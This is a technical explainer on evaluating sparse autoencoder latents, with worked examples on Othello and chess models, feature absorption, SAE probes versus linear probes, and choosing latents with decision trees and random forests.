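Here fᵢ(x) is the value of latent i for the activation x. If the latent's highest value is 8 and t is 0.1, the latent counts as active when its value is above 0.8. Karvonen and colleagues tried values of t from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and 0.2 or lower usually worked best. They compared the detector's outputs with the true board to calculate its precision, recall and F1.

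Suppose C4 is "mine" (it holds a disc of the player to move) in 500 of 1,000 Othello positions, and D4 is also mine in 200 of those 500. A latent that is active only when both squares are mine is never wrong about C4, so its precision for "C4 is mine" is 1. But it is active in only 200 of the 500 positions, so its recall is 0.4:

F1 = (2 × 1 × 0.4)/(1 + 0.4) = 0.57

A detector that always outputs yes would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67. A latent that is active on every input can therefore have a higher F1 than one with no false positives for C4.

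### Coverage and board reconstruction

Karvonen and colleagues combined these detectors into two scores for a whole SAE. Coverage measures how well individual latents match individual properties. For every property g in a list G, it takes the highest F1 that any latent achieves, and then averages over the list:

coverage = (1/|G|) Σ_g maxᵢ,ₜ F1(φᵢ,ₜ; g)

Board reconstruction allows latents to share the work. Using 1,000 games, Karvonen and colleagues listed all the properties that each latent detects with a precision of at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, they predicted the board with a simple rule:

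predict g if at least one latent listed for g is active

They calculated F1 for each predicted board and averaged over the boards.

Coverage and board reconstruction give different results if we add a latent that is active when C4 is mine and D4 is not. For "C4 is mine", this latent has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.6 and an F1 of 0.75. Coverage is 0.75 because it uses only this better latent. Board reconstruction uses both latents and detects "C4 is mine" perfectly. But combining latents also combines their errors. If ten latents are each active in 20 positions, all correct in the same 19 but each wrong in a different one, their combined precision is only 19/29, or 0.66.

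Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs for each game on activations after layer 6. These are the best scores for the pieces on each square:

| Method | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on an untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

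Together, the latents encode most of the board state, but single latents often don't match single squares. Karvonen and colleagues found many that detect a configuration, such as a white pawn on E4 together with a white knight on F3. Such a latent has high precision but low recall for each piece.

The Othello coverage score is probably too low. Cao and colleagues point out that the evaluation leaves out empty squares but still divides by all 192 combinations of square and state, so a perfect SAE would score only 128/192 = 0.667. If the published 0.52 was calculated this way, the average F1 for the 128 properties that count is 0.78. Cao and colleagues also reran both scores on eight SAE designs with similar numbers of active latents, and reconstruction ranged from 0.46 to 0.94 depending on the design. For chess, the appendix to the paper by Karvonen and colleagues gives lower scores than its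 main table, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction, but coverage is still well below reconstruction.

### Latents that track the stage of the game

A latent can achieve high precision just by being active early in the game, because the white king is almost always on E1 in the first few moves of chess. Karvonen and colleagues therefore excluded pieces on their starting squares. Including these pieces raised the reconstruction score of an SAE trained after the first layer from 0.01 to 0.52, even though probes find very little information about the board at that layer.

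They also tested properties that matter for chess strategy, and repeated the test on an untrained network. The results vary widely:

| Property of the player to move | Best latent, trained network (F1) | Best latent, untrained network (F1) | Linear probe, trained network (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is in check | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Has a queen | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Can give check next move | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
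| Has a pinned piece | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Attacks several major pieces (a fork) | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.68 |

The score of 0.96 for having a queen is less impressive when compared with the untrained network's. Players usually lose their queens late in the game, so a latent that tracks the length of the game record can do well. The 0.52 for being able to give check may come from a latent that is always active, since such a latent gets an F1 of 0.52 if the property holds in 35% of positions.

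The perfect score for being in check is also weaker evidence than it seems, because chess notation marks a check with a plus sign. A latent could detect that symbol instead of working out which pieces attack the king. The low score on the untrained network doesn't rule this out, because training could have taught the network to copy the symbol's information forward.

A latent can also score badly because the researcher tests it against the wrong description. One chess latent seemed to detect a knight on either E2 or E7. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that it detects an opponent's knight one square in front of the opponent's back rank, which means E7 when White is to move and E2 when Black is. If so, a test for "a knight is on E7" over both players' turns would give misleading results, because on Black's turns the latent would miss knights on E7 and produce false alarms for White knights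 on E2.

### Nine of 180 Othello properties

Another experiment in 2024 had a much more discouraging result. The researchers trained their own copy of Othello-GPT and fitted linear probes for mine, yours and empty on each square. All the probe directions had an AUC above 0.9 except the 12 for the four central squares, which left 180 properties that an SAE could be expected to find. But an SAE with 1,024 latents, trained on activations after layer 6, had latents with an AUC above 0.9 for only 9 of them.

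All nine latents detected empty squares, the easiest property to decode. None of the 120 properties about a disc's owner passed. The best latent for ownership had an AUC of 0.86 and detected a disc in a corner, where discs never change colour. The number of properties that passed later rose to 33 of 180 when the researchers tried earlier layers and let the SAE's encoder and decoder have separate weights.

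The criterion explains part of the contrast with Karvonen and colleagues. Take the latent that is active only when C4 and D4 are both mine. It is active in 40% of the positions where C4 is mine, and these rank above every position where C4 is not. In the other 60% its value is zero, the same as in the negative cases, and ties count as half:

AUC = 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70

A latent with no false alarms needs a recall above 0.8 to get an AUC above 0.9. The companion latent, which is active when C4 is mine and D4 is not, has an AUC of 0.80 and also fails. An SAE with only these two latents for C4 would therefore score zero out of one by the AUC criterion, 0.75 for coverage, and 1 for reconstruction.

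The models and SAE training also differed. The other study's model had an error rate of about 5%, whereas Karvonen and colleagues used the original Othello-GPT, whose top prediction is almost never illegal. Their SAEs had 4,096 or 8,192 latents and were trained on 300 million tokens, compared with 1,024 latents and about 21 million tokens in the other study. They also reported the best of hundreds of SAEs. The less accurate model is unlikely to be the main cause of the different results, since another team said informally that it had found results very similar to the other study's on the original Othello-GPT.

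Latents that score low on a list of squares can still be meaningful. One latent that matched no single square seemed to be active when all five squares from F2 to F6 were white. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) concludes that SAEs give more robust and better separated insights into Othello-GPT than linear probes, which it says mainly detect features useful for classification. This is compatible with the scores above. The probes were clearly better for properties that a researcher already has in mind, but an SAE can reveal combinations that nobody would have thought to train a probe on.

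### Why the sparsity penalty favours combinations

The sparsity penalty favors low total activity, whether or not the latents match the model's features. Suppose "C4 is mine" and "D4 is mine" have perpendicular directions and each has strength 1. When both hold, the penalty for an SAE with one latent per square is 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent for the combination, with a direction of length 1 halfway between the two, gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of only √2, or about 1.41.

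Joseph Bloom, an SAE researcher who commented on the 9-of-180 result, expected this. He argued that even if a model represents A, the SAE may learn latents for "A and B" and "A and not B" instead. He therefore predicted that combinations of latents would classify the board well, and the high reconstruction scores fit that prediction. Combined latents do use up space in the SAE, because covering every case for two squares that vary independently takes three latents ("C4 only", "D4 only" and "both") instead of two, and the number grows quickly with more squares.

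### Splitting and absorption

An SAE can also split a property into narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) looked for latents that detect a word's first letter in SAEs for the small language model Gemma-2-2B. One SAE had a latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". If half of the examples are lowercase, half are capitalized, and each latent detects its own case perfectly, then each has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67 for "starts with L". A test of single latents therefore misses a property that the two latents together detect perfectly.

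Splitting is fairly easy to detect. Chanin and colleagues fitted small linear probes to the best latent, then the best two, and so on, and counted a split whenever one more latent raised F1 by more than 0.03. For the letter L, F1 jumped when they added the second latent. They don't consider such splits a problem in themselves, since separate latents for capital and lowercase letters can be just as useful as a single one.

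Absorption is harder to spot because the gaps look arbitrary. One latent seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but was inactive on "short". A different latent, which responded to "short" in its various spellings, was active there. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with that of a linear probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But its value on "short" was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction.

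Chanin and colleagues then set latents to zero while the model was naming the first letter of "short". Zeroing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. After they removed the probe's direction from that latent, zeroing the latent no longer had much effect. The information that the word starts with S had moved into the "short" latent.

Absorption reduces latent activity, as a combined latent does. The word "short" always starts with S, so one latent can supply both the "short" and "starts with S" directions while the general S latent stays at zero. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which a general feature was active in 25% of cases and a specific feature was active in 5%, always alongside the general one. The SAE learned a latent for the general feature that switched off whenever the specific one was present. That latent had a precision of 1 but a recall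 of 20/25 = 0.8. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered each correctly.

Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones, and was more common in those with more latents or fewer active at once. It mainly causes misses, but it can also mislead a researcher who looks only at the examples where a latent is most active. For a "starts with S" latent, those examples all start with S, so the latent appears to detect the whole property. Absorption could also happen in an Othello model, because a legal move is always onto an empty square. A latent for "D3 is legal" could absorb the information that D3 is empty, and the latent for "D3 is empty" would then be inactive whenever D3 is legal.

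### Co-active latents and compositional codes

If absorption does not occur, the latents for "D3 is empty" and "D3 is legal" are often active together, so one can be mistaken for the other. Suppose a latent is active exactly when D3 is empty, and D3 is legal in 60% of those positions. As a detector of "D3 is legal", it has a precision of 0.6, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.75. It encodes only whether D3 is empty, but its F1 is higher than that of the error-free latent for C4 and D4 on "C4 is mine".

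The 9-of-180 experiment had this problem. Several latents that looked like reasonable detectors of legal moves were detecting empty squares, as their values showed. To test for this, one can keep only positions where D3 is empty and check whether the latent still separates legal moves from illegal ones. A latent that detects only emptiness would then perform at chance.

Testing one latent at a time also misses features in a different way when the SAE uses a compositional code, which represents each feature with a combination of latents. For example, a maze might have 16 possible connections, only one of which is present at a time. If the SAE arranges them in a 4 × 4 grid, with one latent for each row and each column, it needs 8 latents instead of 16. Each connection activates one row latent and one column latent, which together identify it exactly. But each of those latents is also active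 for three other connections, so on its own it detects the connection with a precision of 0.25, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.4. One of the two maze models has a code of this type.

Board reconstruction can handle a property that is split across several latents, because it counts the property as present if any of the precise latents is active. It can't recover a compositional code, in which two latents must both be active to indicate the property, because neither latent passes the precision test alone. Low scores on both measures therefore don't show that the information is missing from the SAE.

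### Latents and plain probes on text

On ordinary text, researchers can still test whether latents help detect properties that people labelled. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They ran the texts through the language model Gemma-2-9B and recorded the activation at the last token after layer 20.

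For the SAE probes, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and fitted a linear probe to only those. They compared these probes with five methods that use the activations directly, including ordinary logistic regression and small neural networks. To avoid choosing methods based on test results, they selected the best method for each task on validation data and measured its AUC on test data. They did this both with and without the SAE probes among the options.

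With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected latents to be more useful in difficult conditions, where starting from meaningful units might prevent a probe from learning accidental patterns. They found no such advantage:

| Condition | What they varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
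| Unequal classes | Positives made up 5% to 95% of the data | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | SAE probes did no better than logistic regression |
| Changed inputs | Eight tasks with, for example, another language or altered names | SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression |

An earlier Anthropic study used each latent's highest value over all the tokens of a text and found that SAE probes had a slight advantage on one dataset. When Kantamneni and colleagues used the same method, SAE probes performed best on 19.6% of datasets instead of 2.2%. But their share fell to 8.7% when the competing methods could also learn which tokens to use, so much of the apparent advantage had come from giving the SAE probes more of the text.

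Individual latents produced both kinds of error:

- **A false find:** One latent distinguished AI-generated from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but it was mainly active on punctuation. In that dataset, AI text more often ended in a full stop and human text in a space.
- **A miss:** A latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text. It fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French, because the latent was not active on the French phrase.

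One latent was active on ungrammatical sentences, and its activations often conflicted with the labels in a standard grammar dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues checked the labels with three language models and found that many of the disputed ones were wrong. On these mislabelled sentences, the single latent was more accurate than either logistic regression or a probe on 128 latents, possibly because both had learned from the wrong labels. Logistic regression also flagged many of the errors, so finding them did not require an SAE.

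Researchers who choose the latent with the largest difference in means can miss a better detector of the property. Suppose one latent averages 10 on inputs with the property and 8 on inputs without it, while another is always 1 with the property and 0 without it. The first has the larger difference, so researchers would choose it, although the second detects the property perfectly. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) used this method in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* and acknowledge this weakness. It matters less when a probe can draw on hundreds of latents, as theirs could, than when a researcher keeps only one.

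Tyagi and Heimersheim also tested probes with even fewer examples, using only 1 to 10 positives. Adding many negatives, rather than using equal numbers of positives and negatives, raised the average AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 for detecting spam and 0.055 for detecting dishonest answers. Kantamneni and colleagues' tests with little data also had few negatives. Tyagi and Heimersheim averaged the gain from adding negatives over several kinds of probe, so it is not specific to latents.

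### Sparse autoencoders in 2026

In late 2026, SAEs remain a standard tool for exploring what a model represents. For a property that researchers can label, though, a plain probe is usually the better detector, and current benchmarks can't establish that a latent is one of the model's own features. The gap between probes and latents also appears outside text and games. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicted errors in reconstructing a particle's direction with an AUC of 0.925, while no single latent passed the validation tests. For other properties of the data, the SAE separated two kinds of activity that a standard unsupervised method merged into one direction. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that linear probes and SAEs both fail to generalise to new combinations of concepts.

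False positives are a more serious concern now that SAEs are so large. If an unrelated latent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing a test, about seven of 73,728 latents will pass. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs of this size on Gemma-2-2B but fixed some of their weights at random values. They then measured how accurately the single best latent could classify texts by properties such as profession, sentiment or language, where guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. At one level of sparsity, accuracy was 0.70 for a normal SAE, 0.70 for one whose latents had random output directions, and 0.65 for one whose latents responded to random input directions.

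Testing the chosen latent on new data removes chance matches in the original sample, but a random direction can still correlate with a property on new data. Researchers therefore also need to run the same search on a partly random SAE. The untrained baseline that Karvonen and colleagues used is a different test, because it randomises the game-playing network but trains the SAE normally.

Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, even though their reconstructions explained 71% of the variance. The best design recovered 43%. So an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well but have no latent for a rare property.

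Some of the differences between SAEs are too small for the tests to measure. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran common benchmarks repeatedly on the same SAE. For the type of test that Korznikov and colleagues used, with one latent and five datasets, the scores from two single runs had to differ by about 0.035 before the difference was reliable. The gaps between normal and partly random SAEs ranged from 0.001 to 0.07, so the smaller ones are weak evidence of which SAE is better.

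The test based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets was the most reliable that Chanin examined, and its threshold was only 0.004. On one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, the best single latent was 76.3% accurate on average, and five together were 80.0% accurate. Even with this test, SAEs of similar design were hard to rank. Chanin's artificial tests also included properties made from several features, such as "capital L or lowercase l", because a concept that seems simple to a person may not be a single feature in the model.

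## Selecting small sets of latents with decision trees and other methods

Testing latents one at a time misses any property that an SAE spreads across several of them, so the next step is to look for a small group of latents that together predict the property. Researchers can't try every group, because an SAE with 2,048 latents contains about 2.1 million pairs, 1.4 billion triples and 300 trillion sets of five. They need a rule for choosing a group, and different rules can select different latents from the same data.

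### Five selection rules

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, compared several rules on the MLP neurons of seven Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used more than 100 yes-or-no properties, such as whether a text is in French or a token is a verb. For each property they trained k-sparse probes, which are linear probes that may use at most k neurons. The rules work in the same way for latents:

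- **Mean difference:** Rank the neurons by how much their average value differs between examples with and without the property, and keep the top k.
- **Mutual information:** Rank them by how much knowing a neuron's value reduces uncertainty about the label. This can find a neuron whose middle values indicate the property, which a difference of means can miss.
- **L1 penalty:** Train a linear probe on all the neurons while penalising the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes many weights to zero. Keep the k neurons with the largest remaining weights.
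- **Adaptive thresholding:** Train a probe on many neurons, keep those with the largest weights, retrain on only those, and repeat with ever smaller sets until k are left.
- **Optimal sparse probing:** Search for the k-neuron classifier with the lowest training loss, and continue until the search has proved that no other set does better.

Mean difference and mutual information score each neuron on its own. If two neurons carry the same information, both can rank near the top and waste one of the k places. The other three rules fit neurons together, so they can account for this overlap.

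Gurnee and colleagues then trained the same kind of probe on the chosen neurons, whatever rule they had used to select them. This avoids a problem that Antverg and Belinkov (2021) describe in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. Researchers often rank neurons with a probe and then evaluate the ranking with that same probe, so a good score may reflect a good probe rather than a good ranking.

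These are the average F1 scores on test data, using the best layer for each property and model:

| Rule | 1 neuron | 3 neurons | 8 neurons | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.755 | 0.3 s |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.3 s |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.863 | 0.886 | 32 s |
| L1 penalty | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.906 | 8 s |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.902 | 53 s |

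Selecting by mean difference works almost as well as a search that takes about 180 times as long. Eight neurons chosen at random also do fairly well, so a moderate score from a small set is weak evidence that the set is special.

However, the comparison favours mean difference. To save time, Gurnee and colleagues first cut each layer to the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean difference, or to 50 for the optimal search, so no method could choose a neuron that mean difference had ranked low. The optimal search also had a one-minute limit, which it often reached for larger k, so its sets were not always provably the best. The table leaves out adaptive thresholding, which Gurnee and colleagues recommend for comparing many values of k. They recommend mean difference when speed matters most, and the optimal search when a guarantee is worth the computing time.

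Mean difference also depends on scale. In the earlier example, it ranked a latent that averages 10 with the property and 8 without it above a perfect detector that is always 1 with the property and 0 without it. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) divides each unit's activations by their average nonzero value before ranking. If the two classes are the same size and the larger latent is always active, its difference becomes 10/9 − 8/9 ≈ 0.22, while the perfect detector's stays at 1.

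Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, compared mean difference with the L1 penalty when properties are correlated. They generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and topic, and controlled how often properties occurred together, such as positive sentiment with the topic of science. The L1 penalty was better for very small sets, but mean difference generally became better between five and ten units. Gurnee and colleagues found the reverse order, with mean difference better for one neuron and the L1 penalty better for three or more, so neither rule is reliably better for small sets.

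### How many latents to keep

One way to choose k is to stop adding latents when more would hardly help. *ESSI* (2026), a method for finding visual concepts in SAEs, keeps the smallest set of up to 64 latents whose probe reaches 95% of the accuracy of a probe on all the latents. If the full probe is 92% accurate, the small set's probe has to reach 87.4%.

In Mueller and colleagues' experiments, probes on most types of SAE needed about ten latents before their scores levelled off, even for properties as simple as tense or sentiment. Some properties may have no small set that detects them. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that detect false statements, and performance kept improving until the probe used about 1,024 neurons and was 90% accurate. They suspect the probe was detecting a general response to unexpected completions rather than falsehood.

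A probe may need several neurons to predict a property because of superposition or because the property is made of parts. A model could represent "is an athlete" with separate neurons for footballers, baseball players and so on, any one of which is enough. It could represent "is a living female footballer" with neurons for being alive, being female and playing football, all of which must be active. A researcher can identify the athlete case by checking whether only one of the neurons is active for each athlete. The footballer case is harder to tell apart from superposition, because in both cases one neuron predicts the property poorly and three together predict it well.

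### How a decision tree chooses latents

A linear probe gives each latent a weight, but a decision tree gives an explicit rule for combining them. Each question in the tree asks whether one latent is above a threshold, and the answer determines the next question. To build a tree, the usual algorithm:

1. Starts with all the labelled examples in one group.
2. Sorts the examples by the value of each latent and considers a threshold between every two neighbouring values.
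3. Splits the group at the latent and threshold that leave the two new groups least mixed.
4. Repeats the search within each new group, and stops when a group contains only one label, has too few examples or has reached the depth limit.
5. Predicts the most common label in each final group, or leaf.

The standard measure of how mixed a group is, Gini impurity, is the probability that two examples drawn at random from the group (with replacement) have different labels. If a share p of the group has the property, then

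G = 2p(1 − p)

G is 0 when every label is the same and 0.5 when the labels are evenly divided. For a split of n examples into groups of n₁ and n₂, the algorithm minimises the weighted average

(n₁/n)G₁ + (n₂/n)G₂

The algorithm is greedy, because it takes the best split available at each step and never revises it. With a depth limit of D, each example passes through at most D questions. The whole tree can contain up to 2ᴰ − 1 questions, so a tree of depth 5 may use as many as 31 latents. The selected latents are those that appear in the questions.

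Suppose two latents, A and B, encode a property that is present only when both are on. The data contain 50 positives with A and B on, 25 negatives with only A on, and 25 negatives with only B on. A test of A alone misclassifies the 25 negatives with A on, so its accuracy is 75%. A test of B alone has the same accuracy.

At the start, p is 0.5 and the impurity is 0.5. Splitting on A puts 50 positives and 25 negatives in one group, with an impurity of 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.444. The other group has only negatives, so its impurity is 0. The weighted average is

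0.75 × 0.444 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.333

The tree then splits the larger group on B, which separates the labels perfectly. Two questions give 100% accuracy and identify both latents.

A linear probe could also have solved this example by checking whether A + B is above 1.5, but the tree's advantage is that its rule is easy to read. In preliminary experiments at Anthropic, reported in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained both kinds of classifier to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons. They chose a tree depth of 5 using held-out data. The trees performed worse than logistic regression, but a simplified tree with two levels used only three latents, each of which responded to a recognisable topic such as dangerous pathogens. Its thresholds were all close to zero, so each split effectively checked whether a latent was active. Trees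 trained on latents also did better than trees trained on the original activations, where a single coordinate usually mixes several features.

Spies, Russo and Shanahan (2022) used decision trees earlier, in *Sparse Relational Reasoning with Object-Centric Representations*, to study networks that answer questions about how objects in an image are related. They replaced the part of the network that computes relations with decision trees, each of which predicted one output from the features of two objects. The drop in accuracy measured how far the network's computation departed from simple relations between pairs. They also counted the nodes left after pruning and measured how widely importance was spread over each tree's inputs. Penalising the network for using many features gave smaller trees, but they were still too large to read easily. Spies and colleagues later used trees to find the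 connection features in maze-solving transformers.

### A confound can take the first split

Suppose there is also a latent C that has no part in the encoding but is on in 45 of the 50 positives and 5 of the 50 negatives. Splitting on C gives two groups of 50, one with 90% positives and the other with 10%. Both have an impurity of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, compared with 0.333 for A or B, so the tree splits on C first.

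The result depends on the depth limit. Suppose that three of the five negatives with C on have only A on, and the other two have only B on. With a depth of 2, the tree splits on B where C is on, and on A where C is off. The split on A changes no prediction, because negatives are in the majority on both sides. The tree therefore predicts the property only when C and B are both on, with 93% accuracy. A researcher who simplified the tree by removing the split on A would report C and B as the relevant latents and miss A, although a tree of the same depth that used only A and B would classify every example correctly.

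With a depth of 3, the tree is 100% accurate and uses all three latents. Removing each latent and refitting the tree then shows which are needed:

| Latent removed | Accuracy at depth 3 |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| A | 93% |
| B | 92% |
| C | 100% |

Trees can handle a property that depends on a conjunction, but they don't protect against a confound. Mean difference has the same problem in this example because it scores C at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and A and B at 0.5 each.

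Removal works here because A and B together explain the labels perfectly, but with real data a confound often adds some accuracy. Bricken and colleagues found that their logistic regression classifier relied on a latent for academic formatting instructions, such as a word count and italic headings. In their AI-generated training data, this latent was active mostly on harmless prompts. When they set it to zero and retrained the classifier, performance fell on most of the generated test sets, several of which had the same correlation, but did not change on prompts written by people. A loss of accuracy after removal therefore shows that a latent helps predict the labels in that dataset, which can also be true of a confound.

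### Negatives that separate the property from its correlates

A more direct remedy is to change the examples. Suppose a researcher collects new negatives in which C is on 90% of the time, the same rate as in the positives. Half of these negatives still have A on without B, and the other half have B on without A. Splitting on C now leaves the impurity at 0.5, so the tree splits on A or B first.

In practice, researchers have to guess which correlates to match. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of finding neurons for politicians. A neuron for politics in general will look like a neuron for politicians if the negatives are all names of other people, and a neuron for people will look like one if the negatives are random words.

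Even carefully matched negatives can be too narrow. To find neurons for two-word phrases such as "social security", Gurnee and colleagues used 2,000 texts ending in the phrase and 8,000 that contained only one of its words in the same position. Many single neurons separated the two sets almost perfectly, but on a much wider sample of text they were also active on many different unrelated phrases. The matched negatives ruled out neurons that detect only "social" or only "security", but could not show what else the neurons responded to.

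Random negatives can fail in the opposite way because they rarely include the most relevant cases. One neuron detected scientific paper titles with an F1 above 0.95 when the negatives were mostly random tokens. But paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section titles, which were too rare among the negatives to affect the score. It therefore helps to use both matched and random negatives, and then to check where the chosen units activate in ordinary data.

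If two properties always occur together in the data, no selection rule can separate them without further assumptions. Mueller and colleagues note that a few examples in which only one of them occurs make separating them possible in principle. Their ordinary linear probes scored about the same until the correlation between two properties in the training data reached 0.5, and much worse once it passed 0.9.

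### Duplicates and unstable trees

SAEs can have several latents that respond to nearly the same inputs. Suppose A has an exact duplicate, A′. Once the tree has split on A, all the examples in each group have the same value of A′, so splitting on A′ gains nothing. The tree will leave out A′, although it carries the same information as A. Removing A won't reduce accuracy either, because the tree will use A′ instead. A latent that can be removed without loss may therefore be an irrelevant correlate like C or one of two equally good copies.

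To find the copies, a researcher can remove the selected latents, fit a new tree, note which latents it uses, and repeat until accuracy falls to chance. Gurnee and colleagues recommend this repeated pruning for sparse probes, which also leave out redundant neurons. But later rounds will also select confounds. In the worked example, removing A and B leaves C, which is still 90% accurate.

Small changes in the data can also change the tree. When C is absent, A and B tie for the first split. If one of the negatives with only A is missing, the impurity is 0.328 after splitting on A and 0.337 after splitting on B, so the tree splits on A first. If a negative with only B is missing instead, it splits on B first. This changes only the order of the splits, but when A and A′ separate the data about equally well, a single example can determine which of them the tree uses. An error near the top is more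 serious because all later splits are chosen within the groups it creates.

Researchers can check how stable the selection is by fitting many trees to random subsets of the data and counting how often each latent appears. If two latents are highly correlated, each may appear in only about half of the trees, even though nearly every tree uses one of them. It therefore makes sense to group such latents before counting.

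### Exclusive-or and greedy search

Greedy trees can miss a property if the latents that encode it are informative only in combination. Suppose the property holds when exactly one of latents A and B is on, and each of the four combinations occurs 25 times. This is the exclusive-or pattern that made linear probes fail on black and white Othello discs. A tree can represent it by splitting on A and then B. But splitting on A alone gives two groups that are each half positive, so the impurity stays at 0.5, and the same is true for B. The greedy algorithm will therefore choose any latent that happens to lower the impurity slightly over A or B.

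Mean difference and mutual information also give both latents a score of zero here. Filtering by mean difference first, as Gurnee and colleagues did, would probably discard both latents before a better method could test them together.

Optimal tree solvers search over whole trees instead of choosing one split at a time, so they can find such combinations. They are slower, and a better fit to the training data doesn't always carry over to new data. *Learning Sparse Decision Trees via Transformer Variational Auto-Encoders* (2026) compares greedy trees with the DL8.5 solver on ordinary tabular data. On the "german" dataset, two versions of the greedy tree had F1 scores of 0.63 and 0.58, compared with 0.77 for the solver. On the "heart" dataset, the greedy trees scored 0.82 and 0.84, and the solver scored 0.80.

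### Forests and importance scores

A random forest combines many decision trees, each fitted to a random sample of the examples. Each split can use only a random subset of the variables, so the tree can select other latents when a strong confound or a duplicate is not in the subset. The forest predicts by majority vote and is usually more accurate than a single tree. *ShadowVIMP* describes the forest's built-in test, which predicts each example using only the trees whose training samples did not include it.

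A forest may use hundreds of latents, so researchers need a score to rank them. Gini importance is the total reduction in impurity from all the splits on a latent. Permutation importance is the loss of accuracy after shuffling a latent's values among the examples, which breaks its connection with the label.

The two scores can be very different for the same latent. In the depth-3 tree above, the split on C lowers the impurity from 0.5 to 0.18, which is 64% of the total reduction, so C is the most important latent by Gini importance. But whether C is on or off, the tree then checks both A and B. Shuffling C changes none of the tree's predictions, so C's permutation importance is zero.

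Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues found in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (2007) that Gini importance can also favour variables that have no connection with the label. They simulated 120 examples with random labels and five unrelated variables. One was continuous, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. Over 1,000 runs, Gini importance strongly favoured the continuous variable and those with many categories, because having more possible splits makes it more likely that one will look good by luck. Permutation importance was close to zero on average for all five, but it varied most for the variable with 20 categories, which could therefore look important in a single analysis.

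The same bias could affect latents, because they differ greatly in how often they are active. In 1,000 examples, a latent that is active only five times has at most five possible thresholds, while one that is always active can have 999. Strobl and colleagues recommend using a type of tree that corrects for the number of possible splits and fitting it to samples drawn without replacement. *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) presents a corrected version of Gini importance that is almost as fast to compute as the original.

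In *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (2008), Strobl and colleagues show that trees tend to choose variables that are correlated with informative ones, and that ordinary shuffling then exaggerates their importance. To correct this, they shuffle a variable only among examples that are similar in the variables correlated with it.

In the depth-2 tree above, shuffling C among all 100 examples lowers average accuracy from 93% to 62.5%, so C looks essential. But shuffling C separately among examples with A and B on, those with only A on, and those with only B on leaves accuracy at 93%, so C adds nothing once A and B are fixed. This correction works only if the researcher includes A and B among the variables to hold fixed.

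High scores for correlated variables can be useful. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* points out that in genetics, correlated markers can help locate the one that matters. High scores for correlated latents in an SAE might similarly lead a researcher to a group of related latents, but they would not identify which one encodes the property.

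### Chance finds

With thousands of latents and few examples, some latents will fit the labels by luck. Suppose there are five positives and five negatives, and each of 2,048 latents is on or off at random with equal probability. A given latent matches all ten labels with probability 1/2¹⁰ = 1/1,024, so about two latents will match perfectly. About two more will be wrong on every example, which is just as useful to a decision tree. With 20 examples, the expected number of perfect matches in one direction falls to 0.002.

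Real latents are usually active much less than half of the time, which makes a perfect match less likely than this. But the problem can return in a large tree. After several splits, a group of thousands of examples may have shrunk to ten, and the algorithm again searches all 2,048 latents for a way to divide them. Latents near the bottom of a deep tree are therefore the most likely to be there by chance. Limiting the depth and requiring a minimum number of examples in each leaf both reduce this risk.

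The basic test is to score the tree on held-out data, where a random latent that matched ten labels will be right only about half the time. This works only if the held-out examples weren't used to choose the latents. If someone selects latents using all the data and holds out examples only when fitting the final classifier, a latent that matches by chance will also match the held-out labels. *Beyond SAEs* selects units using only the training data for this reason.

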